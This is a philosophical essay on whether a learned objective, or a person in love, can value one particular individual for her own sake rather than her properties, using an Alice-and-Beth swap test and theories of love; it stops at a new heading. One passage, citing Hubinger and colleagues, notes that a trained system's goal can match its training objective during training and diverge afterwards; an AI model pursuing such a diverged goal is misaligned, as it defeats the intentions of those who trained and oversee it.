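# Can a Learned Objective Value a Particular Person for Her Own Sake, or Only Properties?

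## What it means to value a person and not a property

A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Philosophers more often call this a "final value", and they disagree about what sort of thing can be valued this way. On the property view, every terminal value is a property or a pattern of properties, such as happiness or the satisfaction of preferences, which anyone could have. On the particularist view, a specific person can be a terminal value, and she is not fungible, meaning that nothing with the same relevant features could replace her without loss. A relationship view falls between the two, holding that one person values another for her own sake because of the history or relationship they share.

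The question arises for machines too, because engineers now build systems that learn what to pursue. Such a system might learn to pursue the good of one woman, Alice, or the good of anyone sufficiently like her, and its behaviour might look the same for years either way.

### Terminal values and learned objectives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, separates ends from means in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a very small decision system. Its user has a sister with pneumonia. The system has a list of outcomes (sister lives, sister dies), a list of actions (give her penicillin or don't), a utility function that scores the outcomes 1 and 0, and a function that gives the probability of each outcome after each action. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3. The expected utility (EU) of an action is the utility of each outcome times its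 probability, summed:

EU(penicillin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The system picks the action with the higher expected utility. Its utility function contains its terminal values, and penicillin is not among them. Penicillin has only instrumental value, the value a thing has because of what it leads to, which depends on the system's beliefs. If the system came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would stop choosing penicillin even though its utility function had not changed.

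Yudkowsky uses the same framework to argue that an agent's terminal values can concern things outside its head. He is answering a philosopher who claims that a mother helping her son really wants only the pleasant belief that he is well. An agent has to imagine an outcome to score it, but if it picks the action that leads to the future it represents as "my son is still alive", it steers toward futures in which the son is alive, which is different from steering toward futures in which somebody believes he is.

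The label "sister lives" could stand for the survival of this particular woman, of whoever happens to be the agent's sister, or of someone with her looks and character. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show which one is meant.

Yudkowsky writes his utility function by hand. In value learning, a system infers what to pursue from human behaviour, choices or feedback. Soares explains the motive in a 2015 technical report, *The Value Learning Problem*. A machine acts as programmed, but the program may not match its makers' intentions well, so they might build the machine to "learn what to value". *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a method that uses a person's corrections to a robot. The method treats the corrected behaviour as preferable to the behaviour it replaced, draws further comparisons from what the robot did leading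 up to the correction, and fits a value function to all these pairs. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places such methods in a larger programme that includes identifying which values matter in a given decision and combining different agents' value systems.

Training may not produce the goal the trainers intended. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective, the criterion by which training selects among possible systems, from the mesa-objective, the criterion by which the resulting system selects among its own outputs, if it does so at all. The two can agree throughout training and differ afterwards, so training a system on Alice's welfare does not by itself make Alice one of its terminal values. From here on, "learned objective"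 means the goal a trained system in fact pursues.

### Alice, Beth and three kinds of concern

A particular is an individual thing or person. A property is a feature that more than one thing could have, such as being kind or being in pain. Adams (1979), in *Primitive Thisness and Primitive Identity*, separates purely qualitative features, which he calls "suchnesses", from features that involve a particular individual. Being a homeowner is a suchness, but owning the house at 1011 Rose Avenue, Ann Arbor, is not, because it involves one particular house, even though several people in turn can own it. Adams also uses "thisness" for the property of being identical with a certain individual. This usage could make the dispute look trivial, because if being Alice is a property, then anyone who values Alice values a property. But being Alice isn't a property under the definition above, since nobody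 else could be Alice.

Suppose a household system looks after Alice at number 12. It orders her medicine and notices when she hasn't slept. Beth, who lives next door at number 14, is exactly like Alice, including her jokes and her bad hip, and another copy of the system looks after her. The system at number 12 reliably works for Alice's good, but this behavior is compatible with at least three goals.

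A system's concern for Alice might be de re, directed at Alice herself. If she moves to Lisbon, the concern stays with her. It might instead be de dicto, directed at whoever fits a description, such as "the resident of number 12". If Alice moves out and Beth moves in, the concern shifts to Beth. Or it might be de se, directed at whoever stands in a certain relation to the system itself, such as "the person I look after". If the system is reassigned to Beth, its concern shifts to her.

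Philosophers distinguish "de re" from "de dicto" readings of sentences about what someone believes or what is possible or necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* begins with Quine's sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy", which can mean that Ralph thinks there are spies (de dicto) or that there is a certain person whom Ralph takes for one (de re). Philosophers have drawn the distinction by grammar, by whether another name for the same person can be substituted without changing the sentence's truth, and by whether the person herself is part of what the sentence attributes. The last matters most for valuing. Sally has general grounds for thinking that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. Brenda, from her hotel room, has watched Bill enjoying himself there. Bill's happiness makes both of them right, but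 only Brenda has a belief about Bill in the full sense. Similarly, a system could want whoever lives at number 12 to be well without having singled anyone out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* illustrates de se attitudes with a traditional example from John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives a purer case. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Both want exactly this world, and neither cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting any further fact about the world to be true. A de se goal therefore depends on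 more than what the world is like. Lewis assigns values to "centered worlds", each a world together with a marked inhabitant, and finds that decision theory otherwise works much as before.

Lewis also denies that de re beliefs are a separate kind of mental state. To believe of Alice that she has some feature is to stand in a suitable relation to her, and to believe of oneself that one stands in that relation to someone with that feature. "The shortest spy" is not a suitable way of picking someone out, though Lewis admits that the boundary is vague. He extends this account to other attitudes. If he is right, the system's concern for Alice herself consists of a de se concern plus a fact outside the system, that Alice is the one it looks after. This probably suits the relationship view better than the particularist one.

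### The swap test

A formal test shows whether an objective U, which gives each world a number, singles out a person. Let w be a world, and let π exchange Alice's and Beth's places in it. In πw, Beth has everything Alice had in w (the house, the body, the past, the attention of the system at number 12), and Alice has everything Beth had. Nothing else changes.

U is purely qualitative if U(πw) = U(w) for every w and every such exchange.

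U names Alice if U(πw) ≠ U(w) for some w in which she trades places with someone.

Suppose the pharmacy delivers to number 12 but not to number 14. In w, Alice lives at number 12 with a welfare of 9, and Beth lives at number 14 with a welfare of 4. In πw, they have swapped homes and welfare levels.

| Objective | Score of w | Score of πw |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare of the two women | 13 | 13 |
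| Welfare of the resident of number 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Welfare of "the person I look after", for the system at number 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Alice's welfare | 9 | 4 |

Only the last score changes. The de se objective stays at 9 because the exchange applies to the past too, so in πw the system at number 12 has looked after Beth from the start. Its score depends on which system does the scoring, since the copy at number 14, with the same code and the same goal, gives w a 4. The two copies would work for different women because each pursues the good of "the person I look after", whereas two copies of a system that pursues Alice's welfare would both work for Alice.

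In the second row, "the resident of number 12" is not purely qualitative by Adams's standard, because it refers to a particular house, and exchanging the two houses would change the score. Exchanging persons only detects whether an objective names a person.

It also doesn't show by itself which person the objective names. The score for "Beth's welfare" goes from 4 to 9 in the same exchange, so under a literal reading of the definition, that objective would name Alice too. Exchanging Alice with a third woman, Carol, solves this, because it can change the score for "Alice's welfare" but never the score for "Beth's welfare".

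The swap test differs from a kidnapping because in πw Beth has lived at number 12 all along. If someone removes Alice on Tuesday night and puts Beth in her bed, the change leaves a qualitative trace. The kidnapping would affect an objective such as "whoever has lived here since March stays well", even though that objective names no one. A system that resists having the person in its care replaced has therefore not shown that it values her de re.

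The two people who trade places need not be alike, either. Effingham, Beebee and Goff's *Haecceitism* describes a world in which Elvis Presley grows up to be Emperor of the French, while Napoleon is born in Mississippi and becomes a rock and roll singer. But Adams thinks it absurd that he could have been a plutonium atom or a football game, which is a good reason to limit the exchanges to persons.

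Is πw really a different world from w, though? Adams argues that such differences are real. He imagines two globes, Castor and Pollux, alike in every quality. In one possible world Castor ceases to exist at a certain time and Pollux goes on forever; in another it is the other way round. No quality distinguishes these worlds, but for somebody living on Castor the difference is between being annihilated and somebody else being annihilated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceitism* (2015) gives the name haecceitism to the view that the world could differ in this way without differing in any quality. Anti-haecceitists deny it. For them w and πw are one possibility under two descriptions, and an objective that gives them two scores has made some kind of mistake. (Lewis has a compromise, on which a single world can represent several possibilities, depending on who stands in for whom.)

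We can run the test on a machine without first settling whether haecceitism is true. A decision system scores outcomes described in its world model, which is its internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. The test swaps the entries for Alice and Beth in that model and checks whether the score changes. The result is a fact about the program, so an anti-haecceitist can accept it and still say that the program draws a distinction that corresponds to nothing in the world.

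### Who a goal concerns, and what it promotes

A goal about a person specifies whom it concerns and what about her the system is to promote, such as her survival, her welfare or the fulfilment of her wishes. Suppose a surgeon offers Alice an operation that would give her two more years, mostly in pain, and she refuses. A system that promotes her survival will press for the operation, and one that promotes her wishes will not. One that promotes her welfare has to work out whether those years would be good for her. All of these goals are about Alice, but they lead to different decisions. Lewis makes a similar point about wanting a cat, which could mean wanting a cat's company or wanting legal ownership of one.

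The second slot always holds a property that Beth could have too, such as being alive, faring well or getting what she wants. So even if the system only ever promotes Alice's health, and health is a property, that doesn't establish the property view. A particularist can agree with both points, because the dispute is about the first slot. But a particularist who says that the system should value Alice and not any state of Alice's has not yet specified a goal that a planner could use, because a name alone doesn't describe an outcome to bring about.

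Arguments about the first slot often fail to separate whether an objective that names Alice is coherent, whether a system could learn it, and whether anyone could justify it. The last row of the table partly answers the question of coherence. It gives every world a number, and Yudkowsky's sum works on those numbers as well as on any others, so only the anti-haecceitist's doubt remains. Whether a system could learn the objective depends on the evidence. If every correction Alice makes fits "Alice" and "the resident of number 12" equally well, the system cannot learn from her corrections which of the two to pursue, even if both are coherent. Justifying the objective would take a reason to favour Alice over a woman exactly like her. A system might come to favour Alice through an accident of its training data, which would give no one a reason to approve, and a proof that no reason to favour her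 exists would not show that the system doesn't favour her.

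## The view that only properties are valued for their own sake

People who hold the property view think that no one could give a good reason for favouring Alice over a woman exactly like her, because everything worth valuing in Alice is something Beth has too. They don't deny that people matter. A classical utilitarian cares a great deal about Alice's happiness, but what he values for its own sake is happiness, and Alice matters because some of the happiness is hers. Plato may have held a grander version. In the *Symposium*, the lover ought to end up loving Beauty itself, and Gregory Vlastos objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) recounts, that this is a love of excellences and not of the people who have them. (Scholars still argue about whether Plato meant it.)

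### Three arguments

Value "supervenes" on qualities if two things can't differ in value without differing in some quality. R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, gave a famous example in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Nobody can sensibly call St Francis a good man and add that another man, who was in exactly his circumstances and behaved exactly as he did, might not have been good. If we apply the idea to whole worlds, we get an argument against any objective that names Alice:

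1. Two worlds with all the same qualities are equally good.
2. If Alice and Beth trade places completely, the new world has all the qualities of the old one.
3. So the trade makes the world neither better nor worse.
4. An objective that names Alice gives different scores to some worlds that differ only by such a trade.
5. So an objective that names Alice doesn't measure how good a world is.

As before, being Alice doesn't count as a quality. A particularist could still reject the opening premise, and Adams's globes give some support for doing so, since it matters to a man on Castor which globe ceases to exist. The property theorist can answer that the two outcomes are equally good, though one is better for that man.

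A bigger gap separates what is valuable from what somebody values. A mother can agree that the child next door is as valuable as her own and still care more about her own, without contradicting herself. The property theorist therefore needs a claim about reasons to connect the two.

Hare had one. He thought that moral judgments are universalizable, meaning that anyone who judges one case is committed to judging the same way about every other case with the same universal features. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagines that A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. If B decides that he ought to send A to prison for the debt, he has to accept that C ought to send him to prison, unless he can find a relevant difference between the cases. "But this time it's me" isn't one. If reasons for valuing people work like this, the argument goes:

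1. A reason for valuing one thing is equally a reason for valuing anything else of which the same is true.
2. "She is Alice" is true of only one person, and it doesn't explain why anyone should value her.
3. So a person's ultimate reason for valuing Alice must be a feature that someone else could have.

*Loving Someone in Particular* (Bagley 2015) quotes Niko Kolodny in support of the second premise. Kolodny writes that saying "She is Jane" only identifies a particular with itself and does not explain why Jane calls for any special response.

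Universalizability counts against proper names in ultimate reasons, but it doesn't show that only properties are valued for their own sake. The principle "Everyone should look after her own mother" contains no names, yet it requires different people to look after different women. So universalizability is compatible with the relationship view, on which your reason to value someone is her relationship to you. Hare was also writing about moral judgments, and applying his requirement to love is a further step.

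The third argument is that valuing someone for nothing about her makes no sense:

1. To value someone for her own sake is to respond to something about her.
2. If we set aside every feature that another person could have, nothing about her is left to respond to.
3. So to value someone for her own sake is to respond to features that another person could have.

Bagley has a good example in support of this view. You eat a hot dog at a random picnic table, and on the drive home you think fondly of the table. Every weekend after that, you go back to clean it, shelter it from the weather and replace its rotting beams. (If you doubt that anything can be good for a table, the example can use a shrub instead.) Bagley calls this attitude perverse, and he thinks we need to appeal to reasons for love to explain why. Robert Solomon, quoted in *The Individual as an Object of Love* (Saunders and Stern,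 2023), makes a similar point by asking what is left of a person without any of her properties, and whether anybody could love such a "naked soul".

Bagley says the problem with Table 7-G is that it has no ends. But every person has ends, so having them can't explain why Tom, Alice's friend of thirty years, should love her and not the postman. A particularist can agree that Alice must be a person for anyone to value her in this way, and still say that Tom values *her*. The argument also concerns what makes sense as a reason, not what a system could learn to pursue.

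### The quality view of love

Philosophers have worked out the property view most fully for love, where it looks least promising. Neil Delaney and Simon Keller both defended versions of it, and Keller called his the "properties view" in *How Do I Love Thee?* (2000). James Lewis recently defined what he calls the Qualities View in *The aesthetics of coming to know someone*. On this view, Tom's love for Alice is justified only if he knows that she is worthy of love, and she is worthy of it only if she has love-worthy qualities of her own, apart from her relations to anyone.

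Much ordinary experience fits this view. When people explain why they love someone, they mention her charms and virtues. Being loved gives us some cause to feel good about ourselves, and Keller adds that we want our lovers to recognise the things we value in our own characters. The quality view also explains what is wrong with a man who loves a woman while believing her to be irredeemably vicious.

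The property view also makes sense of unrequited love. In *Loving People For Who They Are*, Protasi describes Luvell, a gay man in a community that rejects homosexuality, who is in love with his married best friend, Belo. Luvell appreciates Belo's good qualities, is sad when Belo is sad and tries to help when he struggles. They have no romantic relationship that could justify Luvell's love, but Protasi thinks he still has reasons for it, which lie in what Belo is like.

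Bagley uses another case to argue that we love people for their qualities. Suppose you are happily married to Smith and have a colleague, Jones, whom you dated for a semester in college. If you had married Jones instead, but were otherwise the same person and knew both of them as well as you do now, would Jones be as lovable to you as Smith is now, and Smith only a moderately attractive acquaintance? Bagley thinks it would be crazy to say yes, and concludes that your reasons for loving Smith come from Smith and not from the marriage. He is probably right that Smith's qualities give you some of those reasons. But the case depends on Smith and Jones being different. If Jones had exactly the same qualities as Smith, it would seem natural that you'd have loved whichever one you married.

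Bagley thinks that only some qualities can be the basis for love. In *Wuthering Heights*, Catherine tells her servant Ellen that she loves Edgar Linton because he is handsome, young, cheerful and rich, and Ellen points out that there are other handsome, rich young men. Catherine really loves Heathcliff, because "he's more myself than I am". Bagley takes her to mean Heathcliff's character, in the sense of the values he lives by. He thinks that even when we love someone's jokes or intelligence, we do so largely because of the outlook in the jokes or the interests that drive the intelligence.

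But people can share values, and Catherine thinks she shares Heathcliff's. Bagley's solution is that people are still making up the values they live by, as musicians improvise. When Keith Richards played the opening riff of "Happy", it was upbeat. With the vocals and drums around it, it became defiant, even pleading. What he was trying to express depended on what he and the others went on to play. Bagley thinks lovers improvise their lives in the same way, each treating the other's judgment as a guide to values they are still working out. Catherine and Heathcliff both prize wildness, and they find out together what counts as wild, whether in an autumn wind, a new way to torment the curate or an interesting bird.

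So Bagley defends a quality view, but only for qualities of an unusual, unfinished kind. In a later survey, *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, he rejects contemporary quality views because they give love the wrong kind of reason, and argues that there are several ways of valuing someone as a particular individual.

Someone could accept the quality view and still reject the property view. Delaney separates the object of love, which is the person, from its grounds, which are her qualities, and James Lewis likewise thinks that Tom can love Alice for her own sake in virtue of what she is like. Whether value belongs to Alice or to facts about her is a further question. Saunders and Stern object that, until someone explains how a quality that others share can justify love for one individual, the quality may turn out to be what Tom loves. The standard objections all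 raise this problem. Saunders and Stern take most of them from Troy Jollimore's book *Love's Vision* (2011), and Protasi adds replacement by a substitute.

### Must Tom love everyone who is kind and funny?

If Alice's kindness and humour justify Tom's love for her, then anyone who agrees that she is kind and funny seems obliged to love her too. Jollimore calls this problem universality. A related problem, promiscuity, is that Tom seems obliged to love everyone else who is kind and funny, including Beth.

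The best reply is that reasons for love permit love without requiring it. We have a reason to read any good novel, but it isn't irrational to leave most of them unread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reasons for love pro tanto, meaning that they count in favour of loving someone without settling the matter. Saunders and Stern object that Tom still has a reason to love every funny person he meets, and more reason to love the funnier ones. The first claim seems harmless, since it isn't absurd that Tom has some reason to love many people he'll never love, but the second leads to trading up.

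Permissive reasons remain purely qualitative because they apply to Beth exactly as they apply to Alice, so they can't explain why Tom loves only one of them. If he loves Alice and wouldn't accept Beth in her place, he loves a particular person whom his reasons didn't single out. The same would be true of a machine that looked for someone kind and funny to help, settled on Alice, and then worked only for her.

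### Trading up

Suppose Carol is just like Alice, only kinder and funnier. If kindness and humour justify love, Tom seems to have a better justification for loving Carol, whom he has never met, than for loving his friend Alice. James Lewis finds this absurd, even without the further claim that Tom should end his friendship with Alice.

On Lewis's reading, Keller accepts that Tom would have a reason to trade up, but holds that the value of fidelity outweighs or silences that reason. This defends Tom's loyalty by appealing to something besides Alice's qualities, since Tom owes fidelity to the person he is already attached to, however she compares with others.

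Jollimore argues that a lover attends closely to the beloved's good qualities, and that appreciating them "silences" the same qualities in other people. Metapsychology's *Love's Vision*, a review of his book, describes the underlying distinction between valuing something and judging it to be valuable. Tom can judge that Carol is funnier than Alice, but that judgment doesn't move him as Alice's jokes do. Jollimore doesn't think Tom is blinding himself, because Tom can still recognise Carol's merits intellectually, and because there is no impartial standpoint from which he ought to compare the two women.

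This seems true to how people love. But the qualities don't determine whom Tom attends to in the first place, so Jollimore's reply refers to an individual, though not by name. If Tom values "the good qualities of the person I attend to", the objective is de se, like "the person I look after", and its score doesn't change in the swap test.

James Lewis tries to do without any such addition. He asks us to imagine that we love an album for its vivacity, soulfulness and musicianship, and that a reliable critic tells us another album has more of all three. We might listen to the other album, but the critic's report gives us no reason to value our own less. On Lewis's account, we love qualities much more fine-grained than "vivacity", and we discovered them only by listening again and again. He thinks the trading-up objection goes wrong by treating love-worthy qualities as coarse ones, such as wit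 or beauty, which we can recognise in strangers. If love-worthy qualities are so fine-grained that we can learn of them only by knowing someone well, we never have more reason to love a stranger than a love-worthy friend.

Here the friendship matters only because it lets Tom learn what Alice is like, so the view remains purely qualitative. It handles the case of the wittier stranger well. It handles Carol's case less clearly once Tom has known her for ten years, unless fine-grained qualities can't be ranked. It also gives Tom no reason to prefer Alice to Beth, whose qualities match Alice's in every detail.

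### A perfect duplicate

Suppose Alice dies one night, and the next morning Beth turns up in her place for the weekly walk with Tom. Beth's memories match Alice's, and Tom doesn't notice the change. Has he lost anything he valued?

Some philosophers accept that he hasn't. *Sketches of Love* first points out that exact qualities rarely recur (Sally's eyes are blue of a certain shade, hue and saturation), but it also leans toward the view that we would love a duplicate who had all the same properties, including memories. Neera Badhwar concludes that the people we love are replaceable in principle, though very unlikely to be replaced in practice, and that we only experience them as irreplaceable.

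This purely qualitative answer is consistent, but it has trouble accounting for Tom's grief when he finds out. A property theorist can say that Alice's death was bad because a happy life ended early. But that is equally true when a stranger dies, so it doesn't explain why Tom should grieve more for Alice than for the stranger when Beth is there with all the qualities he loved.

Jennifer Whiting and Delaney answer by counting a person's history along with her qualities. Alice sat up with Tom in the hospital on the night his father died. Beth remembers doing so, but she wasn't there. David Brink doubts that adding history helps, because it's unclear why having loved someone in the past should justify loving her now, if her virtues fade and someone else has more of them. Still, history distinguishes Alice from Beth, and Beth can never acquire Alice's past.

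It therefore allows a particular individual to matter, but only as the person who shared that past with Tom. Like the goal about whoever has lived at number 12 since March, it rules out an overnight replacement without making Alice's identity matter in itself. If historical features provide the justification, Tom also falls outside the quality view as James Lewis defines it, because having sat with Tom is a relation to Tom.

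Bagley gives two reasons why lovers can't be replaced. The first is that lovers work out with each other the standards they would use to judge a replacement. With a different partner they would have had different standards, so there is no common basis for comparison. The second is that each understands the other through a history that nobody else has. The first reason explains well why Linton or Carol couldn't be a replacement. But Beth, as a perfect duplicate, has all of Alice's half-finished values as they stand on Tuesday, and would presumably develop them with Tom just as Alice would have, so only the second reason still applies to her.

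### When Alice changes

A stroke leaves Alice slow and humourless. If Tom loved her for her jokes, it seems he should now stop loving her. Most of us think a good friend wouldn't, although we don't want love to be entirely blind either. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Delaney as saying that you want your lover to go on loving you if you become a schmuck, but you also want a lover who would never love a schmuck.

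James Lewis replies that love involves continuing attention, which reveals new qualities as the old ones fade. This is plausible for the changes that most friendships go through, but it leaves open why Tom keeps looking for new qualities in Alice when he could find plenty elsewhere. If he would go on looking whatever he found, then something besides her qualities holds his attention, such as their history or simply Alice herself. If he would stop once he found nothing to admire, then the view still appeals only to qualities, and his constancy has a limit.

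On Bagley's view, Tom should expect Alice's values to change, since she was always still working them out, and he can go on loving her for the same developing character. But Bagley accepts that if she changes fundamentally, or if they turn out to share less than Tom thought, it can be appropriate for Tom's love to end. A particularist may find this too weak, but as Soble argues in *The Coherence of Love*, denying that love responds to qualities doesn't guarantee constancy either, because love that has no reasons can also end for no reason.

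### Lists that never end

No list of what Tom loves about Alice, however long, would oblige anyone to love her. Jollimore calls this incompleteness. If the complaint is only that the list doesn't compel love, permissive reasons, which justify love without requiring it, already answer it. Tom may also be unable to finish the list because the qualities are too subtle to put into words. Bagley points out that we can explain why a riff belongs in a song by showing how it fits with the rest, without stating a rule. Tom can similarly explain a joke of Alice's by telling us more about her. Even if Tom can't put a reason into words, Beth may satisfy it too.

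Saunders and Stern go further and argue that even a complete list of properties would leave out the individual. If Alice is just a bundle of qualities, there could be another bundle exactly like her. We might say instead that she consists of "tropes", which are property instances that belong to one thing only, so that Alice's kindness and Beth's kindness are separate items however alike they are. Valuing Alice's kindness would then single her out. But if her kindness is a separate item because it belongs to Alice, this account still relies on the individual and not just on her properties. A haecceity, or "Alice-ness", also singles her out, but Saunders and Stern think that it leaves her individuality a mystery.

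Their own proposal comes from Hegel. There is only one way of being 30 cm long, which a cat and a ruler can share. But there are many ways of being a cat, and we learn what cats are by getting to know affectionate ones and aloof ones. If being funny is more like being a cat, then Tom loves Alice's way of being funny rather than a general quality she happens to have. This ties the quality much more closely to the person. It may well distinguish Alice from everyone Tom will ever meet, but it doesn't distinguish her from Beth, who is funny in exactly the same way.

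## The view that a person can be valued as that very person

Several philosophers start from Tom's reaction to Beth. They agree that when Beth turns up in Alice's place, Tom has lost someone, however well Beth matches Alice, but they disagree about why. Some think he values Alice herself and needs no reason for it. Others think he has a reason, which makes it less clear whether he values Alice herself.

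### Love without reasons

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, thinks the quality view gets the explanation backwards. Alice is important to Tom because he loves her; his love isn't a response to noticing how much she is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that love "is neither affective nor cognitive. It is volitional". He means that love consists in fairly stable motives, rather than feelings or opinions about Alice, and that these motives shape what Tom prefers and limit what he is willing to do. In the definition that Bagley quotes, love is an involuntary and "rigidly focused" concern for the existence and good of the beloved. No one else can take Alice's place, because Tom loves her in her "sheer particularity" and not as an example of some kind of person.

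Frankfurt can therefore explain where final ends come from. Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, quotes him distinguishing what is good in itself from what is an end in itself. A thing is good in itself because of its own characteristics, but it is an end in itself only if somebody adopts it or pursues it. So Alice can be one of Tom's final ends without any fact about her making her one. (Frankfurt also argues that nobody could work out what to care about from reasons alone without going in a circle.)

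His most persuasive case is a duplicate of his daughter. He isn't sure how he would react to meeting one, but he is sure he wouldn't conclude that he had been wrong to love his daughter as he did because he had mistakenly assumed nobody was quite like her. This seems right, and it counts against any view on which love depends on believing that the beloved is unique.

The main difficulty is that Frankfurt seems to allow love of anything. If an object doesn't have to merit love, then nothing is wrong with the man who gives up his weekends to Table 7-G. Frankfurt could reply that the man does love the table, and that we find him strange only because so few people are like him. Bagley rejects views of this kind because some love is irrational and they can't account for that. This is a serious problem for a theory of what justifies love, but much less of one for a theory of what an agent can value.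 If we can make sense of the man, even as a crank, then he has a terminal value that no feature of its object explains.

Critics also doubt that love is a concern for someone's good. Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, says that thinking of a close friend may fill his heart with love, but not with an urge to do anything for the friend. Bagley adds that he could help his friends by doing their laundry but has no desire to. Velleman also thinks that you can love a troublesome relative without wanting to be near him or to benefit him. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that you may still wish to benefit the relative, but that a stronger wish to avoid him swamps it. But these objections concern what love leads Tom to want for Alice. Even if Frankfurt is wrong about that, he could still be right that Tom wants it for Alice and nobody else.

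Irving Singer holds a similar view, on which love bestows value on the beloved and "confers importance no matter what the object is worth". Frankfurt identifies love with the caring, while Singer thinks the caring is an effect of having bestowed the value. Singer tries to leave room for judgments about what the beloved is like, since Tom can't look after Alice's interests without knowing her strengths and weaknesses. But these judgments only guide Tom's care and don't justify his love, so Singer has much the same trouble with the table.

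### The person Tom actually met

Robert Nozick gave a short and influential statement of the particularist view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought that the justice of someone's holdings depends on how she came by them, and he suggested that love is historical in a similar way. Tom may come to love Alice because of her jokes, but he then loves Alice, not her jokes. His love doesn't transfer to someone who is just as funny, or funnier, and it lasts if Alice stops being funny. "One loves the particular person one actually encountered," Nozick wrote, and he admitted that he found it puzzling that love works this way.

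Nozick's idea improves on Frankfurt's by giving Alice's qualities a role in Tom's love. They explain how it began, so he isn't mistaken when he mentions her jokes, but they don't determine whom he loves from then on.

Nozick later moved away from this. Velleman points out that in *The Examined Life* (1989) Nozick explained why love doesn't transfer by saying that nobody else could have precisely the same traits. Velleman compares this to a job description so specific that only one applicant fits it. The employer would take anyone who fit it, and Beth fits it. Nozick also suggested in that book that lovers form a "we", a joint self with which each identifies, so that trading up would destroy part of oneself. Neera Badhwar objected that nobody could then stop loving someone, whatever that person became, and that this is closer to addiction.

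Grau keeps to Nozick's earlier view. He starts with Missy, a dog whose owners were paying for a $2.3 million university project to clone her. They accepted that the clone wouldn't be Missy, but hoped to go on loving in the new dog what they had loved in her. Some critics found the owners too sentimental, but Grau thinks they weren't sentimental enough, because people who could move their love to a matching dog arguably weren't attached to Missy at all.

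In Grau's main case, a friend of yours is about to move to a planet exactly like ours, where she will lead the life she would have led here and do just as well. You will never hear from her again. A perfect duplicate, created just before the move, will take over her job and everything else she does here. Most people would find this disturbing. Grau then reverses the case, so that your friend stays and lives on with a duplicate of you. If she didn't mind, you might well wonder whether she had ever loved you.

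This case is harder for the property theorist than Alice's death was, because no happy life ends early. Your friend's life goes on exactly as well as before, and the duplicate has every quality you valued in her, so neither her welfare nor her qualities explain the loss. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* makes the related point that another copy of a lost book often makes up for the loss completely, whereas you can't get "another one" when someone you love dies.

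Grau thinks the case shows that we value people as irreplaceable, but not that we are reasonable to feel this way. He calls the value we give them "unique value". He also answers the worry about loving a naked soul, which he finds in Pascal, with a reply borrowed from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*. A table is a thing that has properties, such as being wooden, brown and in the room. It is neither a bundle of these properties nor a bare something hidden behind them. Alice likewise has her qualities, and Tom can love her with those qualities, including her jokes, without loving either a bundle or a naked soul. In Grau's terms, Tom values a token, meaning a particular instance, while Pascal assumed that a person who loves must value either a type or a naked soul.

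This leaves the question of why Tom should care about the token when another token of the type is available. Grau appeals to the token's history. The features of a child's crude drawing may give it little value, but a parent can treasure it for its own sake because of who drew it. So final value can depend on a thing's relations to other things. But relations don't always make a thing irreplaceable. Suppose a collector treasures the guitars that Jimi Hendrix played. He won't accept a newly built copy, since Hendrix never touched it, but he may be willing to exchange one of Hendrix's guitars for another. A thing has unique value only if nothing else shares the history that matters, as with the guitar Hendrix played at Woodstock (if he played only one).

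Grau thinks the history that matters between people is the one they share, especially what they have done together as responsible agents. He doesn't think shared agency can fully explain our attachments, because a mother is attached to her infant before the infant is capable of it. He also holds that our attachments are partly "unreasoned", though not irrational.

Like Whiting's and Delaney's appeals to history, this account lets Tom refuse Beth, who wasn't there on the night his father died. The case would be harder if Alice were divided into two women, since both could claim that night as part of their past, but the difficulty there is telling which of them, if either, is Alice. A more serious worry is that Tom may really value whoever sat with him.

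Robert Kraut's *Love De Re* (1986) suggests a solution by comparing love to a proper name. On Kripke's account, a description can fix whom a name refers to without becoming the name's meaning. Suppose people introduce "Alice" as a name for the girl they saw win a race. If it turns out that she cheated, "Alice" is still her name. It stays with her as she grows old, and it doesn't refer to another girl who looks the same. Tom's love could work the same way. Alice's jokes, or the night at the hospital, could have directed his love at her without becoming part of what he loves.

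I find no better model than this for a concern that begins with someone's features and ends up with her.<br>

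## Whether value belongs to persons or to states of the world

Even if Tom's love sticks to Alice the way a name does, there is a quick argument that Alice can't be a terminal value, at least for a machine of the kind Yudkowsky describes:

1. The terminal values of an expected-utility maximizer are whatever its utility function scores.
2. A utility function scores outcomes.
3. Alice is a person, and a person isn't an outcome.
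4. So Alice isn't one of the machine's terminal values.

An action can make it likely that Alice lives or that she sleeps well, which are states of the world, but no action produces Alice herself with some probability. Human preferences seem to work the same way. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, point out that someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple. Promoting is similar, since we always promote some state.

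The conclusion is only that terminal values are states, which isn't enough to establish the property view. "Alice lives" is a state that involves Alice. The objective "Alice's welfare" also scores outcomes, yet the swap test showed that it names her. The property theorist still has to show that the states worth scoring don't involve anyone in particular.

### Things, facts and properties

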